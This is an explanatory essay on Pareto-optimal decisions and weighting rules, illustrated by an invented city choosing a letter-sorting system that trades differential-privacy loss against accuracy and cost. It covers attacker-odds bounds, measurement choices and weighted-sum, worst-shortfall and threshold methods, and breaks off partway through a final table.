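# Choosing between privacy, accuracy and cost: Pareto-optimal decisions and the problem of weights

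## Options, objectives and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics that deals with decisions where no available choice is best for every aim. Public bodies face this problem when they process citizens' data. They want to protect people's privacy, get accurate results and spend little, but progress on one aim often sets back another. The usual first step is to discard any choice if another is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. This step is named after Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), an Italian engineer and economist. It usually leaves several choices, and most of the difficulty lies in picking one of them.

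An invented city uses software to sort citizens' letters by subject, sending a complaint about a street lamp to the roads office and a question about rent to housing. The software learns from old letters, which contain names, debts and illnesses. The city can set up the system in five ways, and the figures for each are also invented.

| Option | Privacy loss ε | Accuracy (%) | Yearly cost (thousand dollars) |
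|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 80 |
| B | 1 | 74 | 90 |
| C | 4 | 86 | 60 |
| D | 10 | 90 | 50 |
| E | 4 | 84 | 70 |

The privacy loss ε (epsilon) limits how much the finished software can reveal about any one letter-writer, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Accuracy is the share of letters that reach the right office. Cost covers engineers, computers and the clerks who re-route misfiled letters. The less accurate options are not the cheap ones, partly because they need more re-routing.

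Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a real system of this kind. It processes about 25,000 scanned documents a day, according to the public record for DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025). The software blacks out personal data before it analyses a letter, and it sorts letters into nine themes, such as a change of address.

Each row of the city's table is an option, one complete way of acting. Each column is an objective, a quantity the city wants to maximize or minimize. Options C and E both have a privacy loss of 4, but C is two points more accurate and costs $10,000 less. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so C dominates E. However the city weighs the three objectives, it has no reason to pick E when C is available.

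None of the other four options is dominated. Nothing can dominate A, which has the lowest ε, or D, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest cost. Only A matches or beats B's ε of 1, but A is less accurate. Only D matches or beats C's 86% accuracy, but D has a much higher ε. Options that no available option dominates are called Pareto-optimal. Plotted as points with one coordinate per objective, they form the Pareto front.

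The word "available" matters. If the supplier of C went bankrupt, E would join the front without having improved in any way.

### The general form

Nothing here depends on letters or on having three objectives. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, a set of lecture notes from Leiden University, write the general problem like this:

f₁(x) → min, f₂(x) → min, …, fₘ(x) → min, for x in X

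X is the set of options, and each function f gives the value of option x on one objective. The arrow means "make this as small as possible". An objective that ought to be large fits in after a change of sign, so C becomes the list (4, −86, 60) and E becomes (4, −84, 70). If y and z are two such lists, y dominates z when

yᵢ ≤ zᵢ for every objective i, and yᵢ < zᵢ for at least one i.

For C and E this comes to 4 ≤ 4, −86 < −84 and 60 < 70, which satisfies both conditions.

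Unlike a ranking, dominance orders only some pairs of options, which makes it a partial order. Lists of numbers don't line up from small to large as single numbers do, so Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, defines the problem in terms of partial orders. Of the ten pairs formed by the city's five options, dominance orders only one. As with a ranking, if P dominates Q and Q dominates R, then P dominates R. With a finite list of options, the city can therefore discard every dominated option and, for each one discarded, still have another that is at least as good on every count.

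Emmerich and Deutz call pairs that dominance doesn't rank "incomparable". The word has a stronger meaning in philosophy, where two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One of A and D may well be better once somebody decides how much privacy is worth, so "unordered" is a safer word for such pairs.

Which options are on the Pareto front depends on the objectives chosen. Emmerich and Deutz use four cars as their example: a VW Beetle (3,000 euros, 120 km/h), a BMW (50,000 euros, 210 km/h), a Ferrari (100,000 euros, 232 km/h) and a Lincoln limousine (60,000 euros, 130 km/h). On price and speed, the BMW dominates the Lincoln. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the front. In the city example, removing the privacy column makes D dominate every other option, which ends the dilemma, while removing the accuracy column makes A dominate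 B.

When a new objective is added, an option on the Pareto front stays there unless it ties with another option on every old objective and is worse on the new one. This is because if each of two options beats the other on some objective, adding another cannot change that. Other options may join the front, so a list with many objectives may rule out very little. Emmerich and Deutz write at one point that a new objective always enlarges the front, which is too strong, but their own later argument supports the weaker claim that options stay and others may join.

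Measurement error can also redraw the front. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, compared five ways of classifying citizens' appeals to a Russian government agency, using 10,000 real appeals. Accuracy and training time already make a small Pareto problem:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a linear classifier | 72 | 8 |
| Weighted word counts with a linear classifier | 75 | 12 |
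| fastText, a lightweight text classifier | 76 | 3 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 78 | 95 |
| BERT, a much larger pretrained network | 82 | 240 |

fastText dominates both word-count methods, and the front consists of fastText, the LSTM and BERT. The agency deployed the LSTM. Its production computers had no graphics processors, cheaper training made frequent retraining practical, and an operator checked every prediction anyway, so BERT's extra four points would not have changed the operator's task. These are sensible reasons, and they are all judgements about how much accuracy is worth in that office.

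But the test set held only 1,500 appeals, and Beskorovainyi considers gaps of one to three points to be within sampling uncertainty. If the LSTM's two-point lead over fastText is due to chance, then fastText, which trains about thirty times faster, dominates the model that the agency deployed. Beskorovainyi, who led the development of the commercial product, defends the LSTM against BERT but does not explain the choice of the LSTM over fastText.

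### The privacy column

Accuracy and cost are familiar quantities, while ε needs a definition. It comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by only a bounded factor. The standard textbook statement is in Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Let M be a procedure that involves chance, let x be a database, and let y be the same database with one person's record added or removed. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

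Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

Pr is the probability over the procedure's random choices, and exp(ε) is 2.718… raised to the power ε. The bound holds in both directions because x and y can be swapped. In the city's case, x is the archive of old letters, y is the same archive without one citizen's letters, and the result is the finished software. A looser version of the bound adds a small term δ to the right-hand side, but δ is zero in the city's table.

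A survey trick older than the definition makes ε concrete. Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents whether they have ever dodged a parking fine. Each resident flips a coin in private. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. A fine-dodger then says "yes" with probability 3/4, which is 1/2 from the honest branch plus 1/4 from two heads. Everyone else says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for "no" answers. So exp(ε) = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. (The two databases here differ in one person's true answer instead of one person's presence.)

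A single "yes" doesn't prove much, but the city can still estimate what share of residents have dodged a fine. If 350 of the 1,000 say "yes", the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.2, or about 20%. The coins make the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 3.0 percentage points, compared with about 1.3 for truthful answers from a random sample of the same size.

The same trade-off appears when a city publishes a count, such as the number of letters about housing. One person with one letter can change that count by at most 1, and Dwork and Roth show that adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough to give the privacy guarantee. The published count is then off by 2 letters on average at ε = 0.5, and by a quarter of a letter at ε = 4. Training a letter-sorter is more complicated, but a smaller ε also means better privacy and less accurate output there.

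That relation is looser than it sounds, because differential privacy is a definition and many algorithms can satisfy it at the same ε. C can dominate E because its algorithm gives the same guarantee with higher accuracy and at lower cost. Part of the apparent conflict between privacy and accuracy can therefore come from bad engineering, which Pareto analysis is good at exposing.

The guarantee also does not cover every harm that can follow from an analysis. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer, after which an insurer raises a smoker's premiums. Differential privacy does not count this harm as a privacy loss, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker's data. In the table, ε bounds only what the software reveals because a citizen's letters were in the archive.

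The factor exp(ε) is about 1.6 for option A and about 22,000 for option D, but it is harder to say what such a factor means for an actual person. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides official advice on judging these guarantees.

### Weights and trade-off rates

To choose one of the four options, the city needs to judge how much each objective matters. A weight is a number that sets how much an objective counts in a combined score. A trade-off rate expresses the same judgment in the objectives' own units, as the amount of one objective the city would give up to gain one unit of another. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a shortfall on another.

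Rates of two different kinds are easy to mix up here. The table fixes the rates on offer, which anyone can calculate by moving along the front:

| Step | Extra ε | Accuracy gained (points) | Points per unit of ε | Change in cost (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | +10 |
| B to C | 3 | 12 | 4 | −30 |
| C to D | 6 | 4 | 0.7 | −10 |

The rate that the city would accept is Keeney's kind, and no test of the software can reveal it. Leave cost aside for a moment. An official who wants at least one point of accuracy for each unit of ε will go as far as C and stop. Another who settles for half a point will go on to D, and one who insists on ten points will stay at A. All three can read the same table correctly and disagree about nothing except what privacy is worth. (Weights bring in such rates indirectly, by way of the scoring rule that combines them.)

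The Pareto test uses no weights because it compares options on each objective separately, ε with ε, accuracy with accuracy and cost with cost. If the city restated its costs in euros, or replaced each ε with exp(ε), C would still dominate E, and the other four options would still be on the front. A privacy campaigner and a budget officer can therefore agree to drop E even if they disagree about how much each objective matters, provided that they accept the list of objectives and the figures.

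For the same reason, the test cannot choose between A and D. A is more private, with an ε of 0.5 against D's 10, but D is 20 points more accurate and $30,000 a year cheaper. Preferring either one means judging whether 9.5 units of ε matter more than 20 points and $30,000 together, and the test contains no information about that. Choosing D because it is better in two columns out of three would count each column equally and ignore the size of the gaps, which is already a crude way of weighting them. Emmerich and Deutz state that once the front is known, somebody still has to decide, usually by weighing the trade-offs or tightening the limits on some objective.

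### Across objectives and across people

Economists use "Pareto optimal" in a different sense. Ehrgott traces the phrase to a 1906 passage in which Pareto described a society where every small change helps some members and hurts others. Pareto was writing about people's welfare, before mathematical optimisation existed. Tjalling Koopmans defined "efficient" points for production problems in 1951, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker extended the idea to optimising several functions in the same year. None of them mentioned Pareto. The earliest mathematical journal articles that Ehrgott found using the term "Pareto optimal" date from 1970.

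The formula is the same in both uses, with each person's welfare in place of each objective, but the results can differ. Moving from E to C improves accuracy and cost and leaves ε unchanged, so it is a Pareto improvement across the city's objectives. It is not one across people, because the company that sells E loses a contract. Conversely, if nobody in the city minded a high ε and everyone hated misfiled letters and high taxes, moving from A to D would make every resident better off, although neither option dominates the other in the table.

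Both versions matter for a public body because the objectives affect different people. Those whose old letters trained the software bear the privacy loss. Accuracy helps people who write in later and the clerks who would otherwise re-route their letters. Taxpayers cover the cost. Some residents are in all of these groups, but a woman who wrote about her debts five years ago and has since moved away bears the risk without the benefit. Setting a trade-off rate between ε and accuracy therefore also means deciding how much risk the city may impose on her for the sake of others.

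The privacy bound ε holds for every person in the archive, however unusual their letters, but accuracy is an average. An accuracy of 86% could mean that the software misfiles about one letter in seven from everybody, or that it misfiles nearly all the letters from people who write in a second language. Beskorovainyi did not test whether error rates differed between groups of citizens, but warns that such differences could lead to longer delays for some people.

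## How privacy, accuracy and cost are measured

Someone had to decide what each column in the city's table would measure. The privacy figures depend on which attacker the city assumes, the accuracy figures on which mistakes it counts, and the cost figures on how many years it spreads a payment over. These decisions can add options to the Pareto front or remove them before anyone sets a weight.

### What an attacker can learn

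Suppose a journalist wants to find out whether a certain councillor has written to the city about rent. In the worst case, the journalist already knows every letter in the archive except the councillor's. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, Swiss Federal Statistical Office, 2026) starts from this case because assuming anything milder would mean guessing what outsiders know now or may find out later.

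Suppose the journalist knows of 412 other letters about rent. If the city publishes an exact count of 413, the councillor must have written one. If the city adds random noise first, a true count of 412 could also be published as 413, so the journalist can't be certain. The journalist can only compare how probable the published figure is with the councillor's letter in the archive and without it. Differential privacy limits the ratio between those two probabilities to at most exp(ε).

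By Bayes' rule, the journalist's new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio. Someone who starts at even odds, 1 to 1, therefore ends at exp(ε) to 1 at most. As a probability, this is

exp(ε) / (1 + exp(ε)),

or about 62% at ε = 0.5, 88% at ε = 2 and 98% at ε = 4. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the same expression as a limit on the precision of such an attack, meaning the share of "this person is in the data" guesses that are right. The coin-flip survey about parking fines reaches the limit exactly. Its ε is ln 3, which makes the limit 75%, and if half the residents are fine-dodgers then 75% of the "yes" answers come from them.

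Even odds suit a journalist who has had a tip-off, while someone who picks a resident at random may start much lower. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) extends the bound to any starting probability, which gives these ceilings for the city's four Pareto-optimal options:

| Option | ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
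| A | 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 36% |
| D | 10 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

Option C could make a journalist with a tip-off almost certain, but one who started out 1% sure would still be more likely wrong than right. De Fondeville avoids choosing a starting point by reporting exp(ε), the largest factor by which any attacker's belief can grow, arguing that relative risks are already familiar from medicine. But the factor of 55 that ε = 4 allows matters little if the attacker first thought the secret had a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and a great deal if they thought it had a 1% chance. An official who wants to know how confident an attacker could become still has to choose a starting point.

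Real attackers usually know much less than this journalist, and their results tend to fall well below the ceilings. Researchers measure the gap by attacking a system themselves and counting their successes. If an attack reliably beats the bound, the software does not deliver the ε that its makers claim, according to *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025). A failed attack does not confirm the guarantee, because a later attack may be better.

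An attack's success rate also means little without a baseline. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) therefore subtracts what the attacker would have achieved anyway. The right baseline can be hard to choose because it depends on the population from which the attacker picks targets. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulation, using artificial records made from the data of 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. An attacker who picks targets from the 2,172 and guesses that all of them are among the 1,000 is right 46% of the time, but must already know that they have HIV. If the attacker picks from all 322,835 young people in the city, the same guess is right 0.3% of the time, but a correct guess would reveal a diagnosis. Attacks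 on the artificial records were also much less precise against the wider population. The usual tests simulate only the narrower case.

Older measures don't use probabilities. A table is k-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details, such as age band and district, with at least k − 1 others. An official can check this by counting, but Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, points out that the protection can fail when it is applied twice to the same data. Suppose one release puts a 37-year-old woman in a group of three women in their thirties, who wrote about debt, damp and noise. Another puts her in a group of three women aged 35 to 44, who wrote about debt, parking and schools. Each release is 3-anonymous, yet anyone who knows her age and that she wrote one letter can tell that it was about debt. With differential privacy, the losses from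 separate releases add up to a known total, so two releases at ε = 0.5 have a combined ε of at most 1.

### Setting ε from a limit on the attacker

Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, run this reasoning backwards. The data holder first decides how much an attacker may gain and then works out ε. Their attacker wants a sensitive fact, such as whether somebody has a disease. They take the attacker's odds that the person is ill if the person's record is in the data, and divide them by the odds if it is not. The data holder then sets a limit B on the factor by which a published result may multiply this ratio, and the formula is

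ε = ½ · ln(B).

The half is there because the attacker now compares two possible records for the same person, ill and healthy, whereas the journalist compared a record with no record. Including either record instead of none can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to exp(ε), so switching between the two records can change it by a factor of up to exp(2ε).

The limit can vary with what the attacker believes beforehand. In Pathiraja and Reiter's illustration, an attacker who thinks participants are no more likely to be ill than anyone else may at most double the ratio, while one who already takes participation as strong evidence of illness may raise it up to fivefold.

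One illustration of this method uses a genetic study of Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. About half of the study's 1,095 participants had the disease, compared with about 1 in 800 people in the population. An attacker who knows these figures gives a participant even odds of having the disease and an outsider odds of about 1 to 800, so the ratio of the two odds is about 800 before any result appears. The illustration allows this ratio to rise fivefold, which makes ε = ½ · ln 5, or 0.805. For an attacker who doesn't know how rare the disease is, the ratio starts at 1 and may only double, which makes ε = 0.347. The data holder cannot know who will attack and so uses the strictest value, 0.347.

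The limits of two and five are examples, not findings about harm. A strictest limit of three would give an ε of 0.55, and a limit of ten would give 1.15. The method turns the choice of ε into a question that an ethics board can discuss. In the city's case, option A would let an attacker multiply the ratio by 2.7 and option C by nearly 3,000, which may surprise an official who considered an ε of 4 small.

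The method does not count what an attacker learns from the fact that someone is in the dataset. In the Crohn's study, that fact raises a person's chance of having the disease from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2, but the formula assumes the attacker already knew this. The method also assumes that one person's record reveals nothing about the others, which can be false in a small dataset or when a whole family writes about the same damp flat.

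### Whether ε is too hard to interpret

Advice on acceptable values of ε varies widely. In a blog post, NIST, the US standards institute that published the guidelines by Near and colleagues, described values below 5 as conservative. It said that values from 5 to 20 also provide robust protection in a variety of settings, and that higher values may still give meaningful protection. Yet at ε = 5, an attacker who starts from even odds could become more than 99% certain. Both can be right, because NIST's view is based on experience with deployed systems and the 99% figure is a worst-case limit.

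Pilgram and colleagues asked 13 specialists in data privacy to score statements in three anonymous rounds. The panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of risk in synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, unless it is close to 0. It wanted data holders to run the same tests on differentially private data as on any other. Two of the 13 were unsure, and the main objection was that the requirement should be "small" rather than "close to 0". But researchers have described values as different as 0.1 and almost 10 as small or acceptable, and government and industry have deployed systems with values from 0.1 to over 18.

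Cyffers accepts that ε is hard to interpret but argues that privacy risk is hard to estimate by any method. People are bad at judging probabilities, and data holders who trusted their intuition have often been wrong. In the 1990 US census, a ZIP code, a birth date and a sex were enough to single out 87% of respondents. Cyffers adds that most people cannot say what accuracy a classifier needs either, and nobody has abandoned accuracy for that reason. It matters more that a measure has good properties, for example that no later processing of a result can weaken the guarantee.

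Cyffers also argues that a large ε can still give real protection. If the coin-flip survey had 3,790 possible answers, one for each emoji, instead of two, the reported emoji would be wrong 99.92% of the time at ε = ln 3, about 1.1. For it to be right three times out of four, as in the yes-or-no survey, ε would have to be about 9.3. This is a good argument against judging ε without looking at the task, but it holds only if the observer has no idea of the answer. At that ε, someone who had already narrowed the answer down to two emojis, and then saw one of them reported, would have odds of over 11,000 to 1 of being right.

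The two positions differ less on what to do when ε is large. Cyffers sees a large ε as a sign that nobody has yet managed to do the task privately, and thinks the data holder should then not claim full privacy. Cyffers also values attack tests, which the panel wants used routinely. The remaining disagreement is about whether to trust the test or ε when the test is reassuring but ε is large.

An ε value alone also doesn't fully describe a privacy guarantee. Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts in 2024 about what data holders should disclose. The values they considered normal ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five preferred 4 or less, one said that above 10 there is "basically no privacy", and another would accept 20 for complex data. Seven thought that people often overlook the unit of privacy, the person or thing that the guarantee protects. The city's ε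 covers all the letters from one citizen. A supplier that protected each letter separately could advertise an ε of 0.5, but a woman with ten letters in the archive would have a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 5.

The period over which ε is counted also matters. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first deployment but allowed 16 per day. Adding the daily values gives 112 for a week.

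Eleven of the 12 experts welcomed the interviewers' idea of a standard label, similar to the nutrition table on food. A sample label, *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, lists an ε of 2 and classes only values above 20 as non-ideal. A label like this would make suppliers' claims easier to compare, but someone still has to choose the cut-off, and five of the experts would have set it much lower.

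### Which mistakes count

Accuracy may be more familiar than ε, but it can mislead just as badly. Suppose the city's software also has to flag urgent letters, such as those about an eviction or a gas leak. A test on 1,000 letters gives these invented results:

| Letters from | Number | Urgent | Urgent and flagged | Not urgent but flagged | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 80 | 72 | 92 | 89 |
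| Second-language writers | 100 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| All writers | 1,000 | 100 | 77 | 117 | 86 |

The software classifies 86% of the letters correctly. A program that never flagged anything would classify 90% correctly, because only 100 of the 1,000 letters are urgent. Of the 194 letters the software flags as urgent, 117 (about 60%) are not. It also misses three-quarters of the urgent letters from second-language writers.

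Replacing accuracy with another score doesn't remove the problem. The share of flags that are right is 40% here, but it would be 86% if half the letters were urgent and the software worked just as well on each kind. Pilgram and colleagues criticize the F1 score for a similar reason. It combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases found, and it changes with how common the true cases are. The city has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more gas leak, and that decision is already a weight within a single column.

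Small groups are harder to measure, too. The 60% for second-language writers is based on 100 letters and has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with about 1 point for the overall figure. Privacy protection makes small groups even harder to measure when the city publishes counts. The average error of 2 letters at ε = 0.5 is 0.2% of the count for a district with 1,000 letters and 20% for a village with 10. One expert whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed judged accuracy relative to group size, and considered groups of 50 or 100 usable and groups of 10 problematic. In the 2023 draft of their guidelines, Near and colleagues warned that some differentially private techniques can create or magnify bias.

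For statistics, de Fondeville asks whether an analyst would still reach the same conclusion from the protected figures, for example when testing whether an average is above zero. The privacy setting here is μ, which is related to ε but used for noise that follows a bell curve. As with ε, a smaller value means stronger privacy. To keep the risk of missing a real effect within 1% of its unprotected level, μ has to be at least 7.9 with 15 records, 0.28 with 100 and 0.048 with 500. Kulynych and Honkela suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious conversion, so a μ of 0.28 corresponds to an ε of about 1.4. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy therefore depends heavily on the amount of data, and may be much harsher for a small town than for a capital.

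### What counts as cost

The city's cost column combines supplier payments, computing and staff time into one dollar figure, which can hide the differences between them. Computing is sometimes limited by the available hardware rather than by its price, as it was for the Russian agency that had no graphics processors in its production computers. Staff time depends on skills that a city may not have. In their draft, Near and colleagues compare writing differentially private software to writing cryptography, because both are easy to get wrong, and recommend using existing libraries. For a city without in-house experts, consultants' fees may be the main cost of privacy.

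If staff time is included in cost, cost also depends on accuracy. Suppose the city receives 50,000 letters a year and re-routing a misfiled one takes three minutes. Option C's 14% error rate then takes up 350 hours of staff time a year, and option D's 10% takes up 250. A score that rewards accuracy and penalises cost counts the same misfiled letters twice. This is reasonable if accuracy represents the citizen's wait and cost represents the clerk's time, but it gives accuracy more influence than its weight alone would.

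The yearly cost of an option with a one-off expense also depends on how many years that expense is spread over. Suppose C costs $120,000 to build and $36,000 a year to run. Spread over five years and ignoring interest, this comes to the $60,000 a year in the table. E is a subscription at $70,000 a year with no upfront cost. If the city expects to replace its software after three years, C costs $76,000 a year. E is then cheaper than C, so C no longer dominates it and E joins the Pareto front.

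### Harms that ε does not measure

ε bounds only what the city's releases reveal, so it offers no protection against the city itself. A clerk can look up a neighbour's debts in the archive whatever the value of ε, and the draft by Near and colleagues notes that a leak of the raw data would completely nullify the privacy guarantee. Option A would still have the better privacy figure even if it required the city to keep every letter for ten years and option C allowed the city to delete them after training.

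Some systems reduce this danger by adding noise before the data holder sees anything, as in the coin-flip survey. Their privacy guarantees can look weaker because they don't rely on people trusting the operator. Cyffers explains that when n people each add the same amount of noise to what they send, ε is about √n times smaller if the guarantee assumes a trustworthy server than if it doesn't. With 10,000 participants, the same system could have an ε of 0.05 with that assumption or 5 without it.

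ε also does not capture whether information is used outside its original purpose. A man may tell the housing office about his illness to get a ground-floor flat, but object if the tax office reads about it. Cyffers draws here on contextual integrity, a framework that describes a flow of information by its sender, the person it concerns, the recipient, the kind of information and the conditions of the transfer. Changing the recipient can turn a proper use into a violation without changing ε.

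With surveillance, the harm is the purpose of the task. If the city trained software on the letters to pick out residents with a mental illness, the software could only work by revealing what they most want to keep private. Cyffers calls adding differential privacy to such a task privacy-washing. Higher accuracy would make things worse for those residents, so the city could not assume that a higher figure in the accuracy column is better. It could add columns for other measures, such as the number of staff with access and the years it keeps each letter. It could also rule out some uses before drawing up a table.

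## What a weight does to the choice

A, B, C and D all remain on the Pareto front however carefully the city measures its objectives, so someone has to pick one. The usual method is to combine each option's three figures into a single score. Three scoring rules are common, and they can lead to different choices from the same table.

### Three rules

Privacy loss, percentages and dollars cannot be added directly, so the city first normalises them to a common range. A simple method gives the best value in each column a 1, the worst a 0, and the others a proportional score in between. An accuracy of 74% becomes (74 − 70)/(90 − 70) = 0.20, and a cost of $60,000 becomes (90 − 60)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

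Privacy can be scored on at least two reasonable scales. A linear score, (10 − ε)/9.5, falls by the same amount for every extra unit of ε, while a logarithmic score, ln(10/ε)/ln 20, falls by the same amount every time ε doubles.

| Option | Privacy, scored on ε | Privacy, scored on log ε | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
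| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are an option's scores for privacy, accuracy and cost, the city picks the option with the highest

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃.

The weights usually add up to 1, but this is only a convention. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, note that multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the choice, so only their ratios matter. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and privacy scored on ε, C scores highest at 0.70, followed by E at 0.62, A at 0.56, B at 0.52 and D at 0.50.

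The worst-shortfall rule starts from how far an option falls short of the best value on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by its weight and keeps only the largest result:

max { w₁(1 − s₁), w₂(1 − s₂), w₃(1 − s₃) }.

The option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest wins. *Divide and Learn* (2026), a paper on optimisation problems such as vehicle routing, gives a more general form of this rule that measures distances from a reference point, usually the best value of each objective. With the weights above, C's largest weighted shortfall is 0.18, on privacy. A and B both get 0.25 and D gets 0.50, so C wins again. But E also gets 0.18, because it has the same ε as C and privacy is its largest shortfall too, so its lower accuracy and higher cost don't count. The rule can therefore tie a dominated option with the one that dominates it, and the city should discard dominated options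 first or break ties with a weighted sum.

The threshold method has no weights. The city optimises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others:

make f₁(x) as small as possible, subject to f₂(x) ≤ L₂ and f₃(x) ≤ L₃.

Here f₁ could be the error rate, f₂ the privacy loss and f₃ the cost. If the city wants the highest accuracy with an ε of at most 1 and a cost of at most $90,000, it gets B.

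This method has its own difficulties. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) describes them for the computer-aided design of structures. If the limits are too strict, no option meets them, as would happen if the city kept ε at 1 and cut the budget to $75,000. A limit that is too loose has no effect. Ties can also let in a dominated option. If the city asked for the lowest ε with at least 80% accuracy and a cost of at most $75,000, C and E would tie at an ε of 4.

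### Why positive weights never pick a dominated option

The weighted sum doesn't have this problem as long as every weight is above zero. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose x has the highest weighted sum, but y dominates x. Then y scores at least as high as x on every objective and higher on at least one. Multiplying by positive weights preserves each of these inequalities, and adding them up gives

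w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + w₃s₃(y) > w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + w₃s₃(x).

So x did not have the highest sum after all.

The proof works for any number of objectives. It also works for either privacy scale, because both rank a smaller ε higher. It fails if a weight is zero. Suppose there were a sixth option identical to B but costing $100,000. With no weight on cost, the two would tie.

### An option that no weights can pick

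The converse would be that every Pareto-optimal option wins under some set of weights, and this is false. Option B is a counterexample if the city scores privacy on the logarithm of ε. Write p, a and c for the weights on privacy, accuracy and cost. B beats A only if

0.77p + 0.20a > p + 0.25c, which means 0.20a > 0.23p + 0.25c.

So accuracy must have more weight than privacy. B beats C only if

0.77p + 0.20a > 0.31p + 0.80a + 0.75c, which means 0.46p > 0.60a + 0.75c.

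So accuracy must have less weight than privacy. No weights can do both, and B never wins, although no option dominates it.

The same result follows without any inequalities. A blend of 70% of A's scores and 30% of C's has 0.79 for privacy, 0.24 for accuracy and 0.40 for cost, which beats B's 0.77, 0.20 and 0 on every objective. The blend's weighted sum is therefore higher than B's whatever the weights are. Since that sum is 70% of A's weighted sum plus 30% of C's, at least one of A and C must outscore B.

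In a plot of the options, with better values towards the upper right, a weighted sum works like a straight ruler (or a flat sheet, for three objectives) that slides in from the upper right until it touches a point. The weights set its tilt. It can touch only the convex outer edge of the front, and B sits in a dent between A and C, so no weights select it. De Weer and colleagues state that if the attainable points, together with everything worse than them, form a set without dents, then every Pareto-optimal point wins under some weights, though some of the weights may have to be zero.

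If the city scores privacy on ε itself, the dent disappears. B's privacy score is now 0.947 and C's is 0.632, and the two conditions become

0.20a > 0.053p + 0.25c and 0.316p > 0.60a + 0.75c.

With no weight on cost, B wins when the accuracy weight a is between 0.26 and 0.53 times the privacy weight p. At weights of 0.72 on privacy and 0.28 on accuracy, near the middle of that range, B scores 0.738, against 0.720 for A, 0.679 for C and 0.280 for D. B can still win if cost has a small positive weight, up to about 0.07.

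Leaving cost out altogether, these are the privacy weights at which each option wins, with accuracy getting the rest:

| Winner | Privacy weight, scored on ε | Privacy weight, scored on log ε |
|---|---|---|
| A | above 0.79 | above 0.54 |
| B | 0.66 to 0.79 | none |
| C | 0.24 to 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| D | below 0.24 | below 0.40 |

Changing the scale does not affect which options are Pareto-optimal, but it can change the shape of the front. Switching from dollars to euros, or otherwise stretching a scale evenly, is harmless because different weights can compensate. Taking a logarithm stretches the scale unevenly, and no weights can compensate for that. Other uneven scales can have the same effect. If the city scored privacy by the highest belief that an attacker starting from even odds could reach, there would again be no weights under which B wins.

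An official who will not go above an ε of 1 and wants the best accuracy within that limit still has a clear reason to pick B. The weighted sum cannot represent this preference on the logarithmic scale, because it always lets enough accuracy or money make up for a loss of privacy.

### How the other two rules reach B

The threshold method can reach every Pareto-optimal option. To reach a given option, De Weer and colleagues set each limit at that option's own value. For B, that means an ε of 1 and a cost of $90,000. But the city has to know B's values first, or find them by trying many limits.

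The worst-shortfall rule has a similar recipe. On the logarithmic scale, B's shortfalls are 0.23 for privacy, 0.80 for accuracy and 1 for cost. The weights should be proportional to the reciprocals of these numbers, which are 4.32, 1.25 and 1. Dividing by their total of 6.57 gives weights of 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15. All three of B's weighted shortfalls are then equal:

| Option | Privacy | Accuracy | Cost | Largest |
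|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
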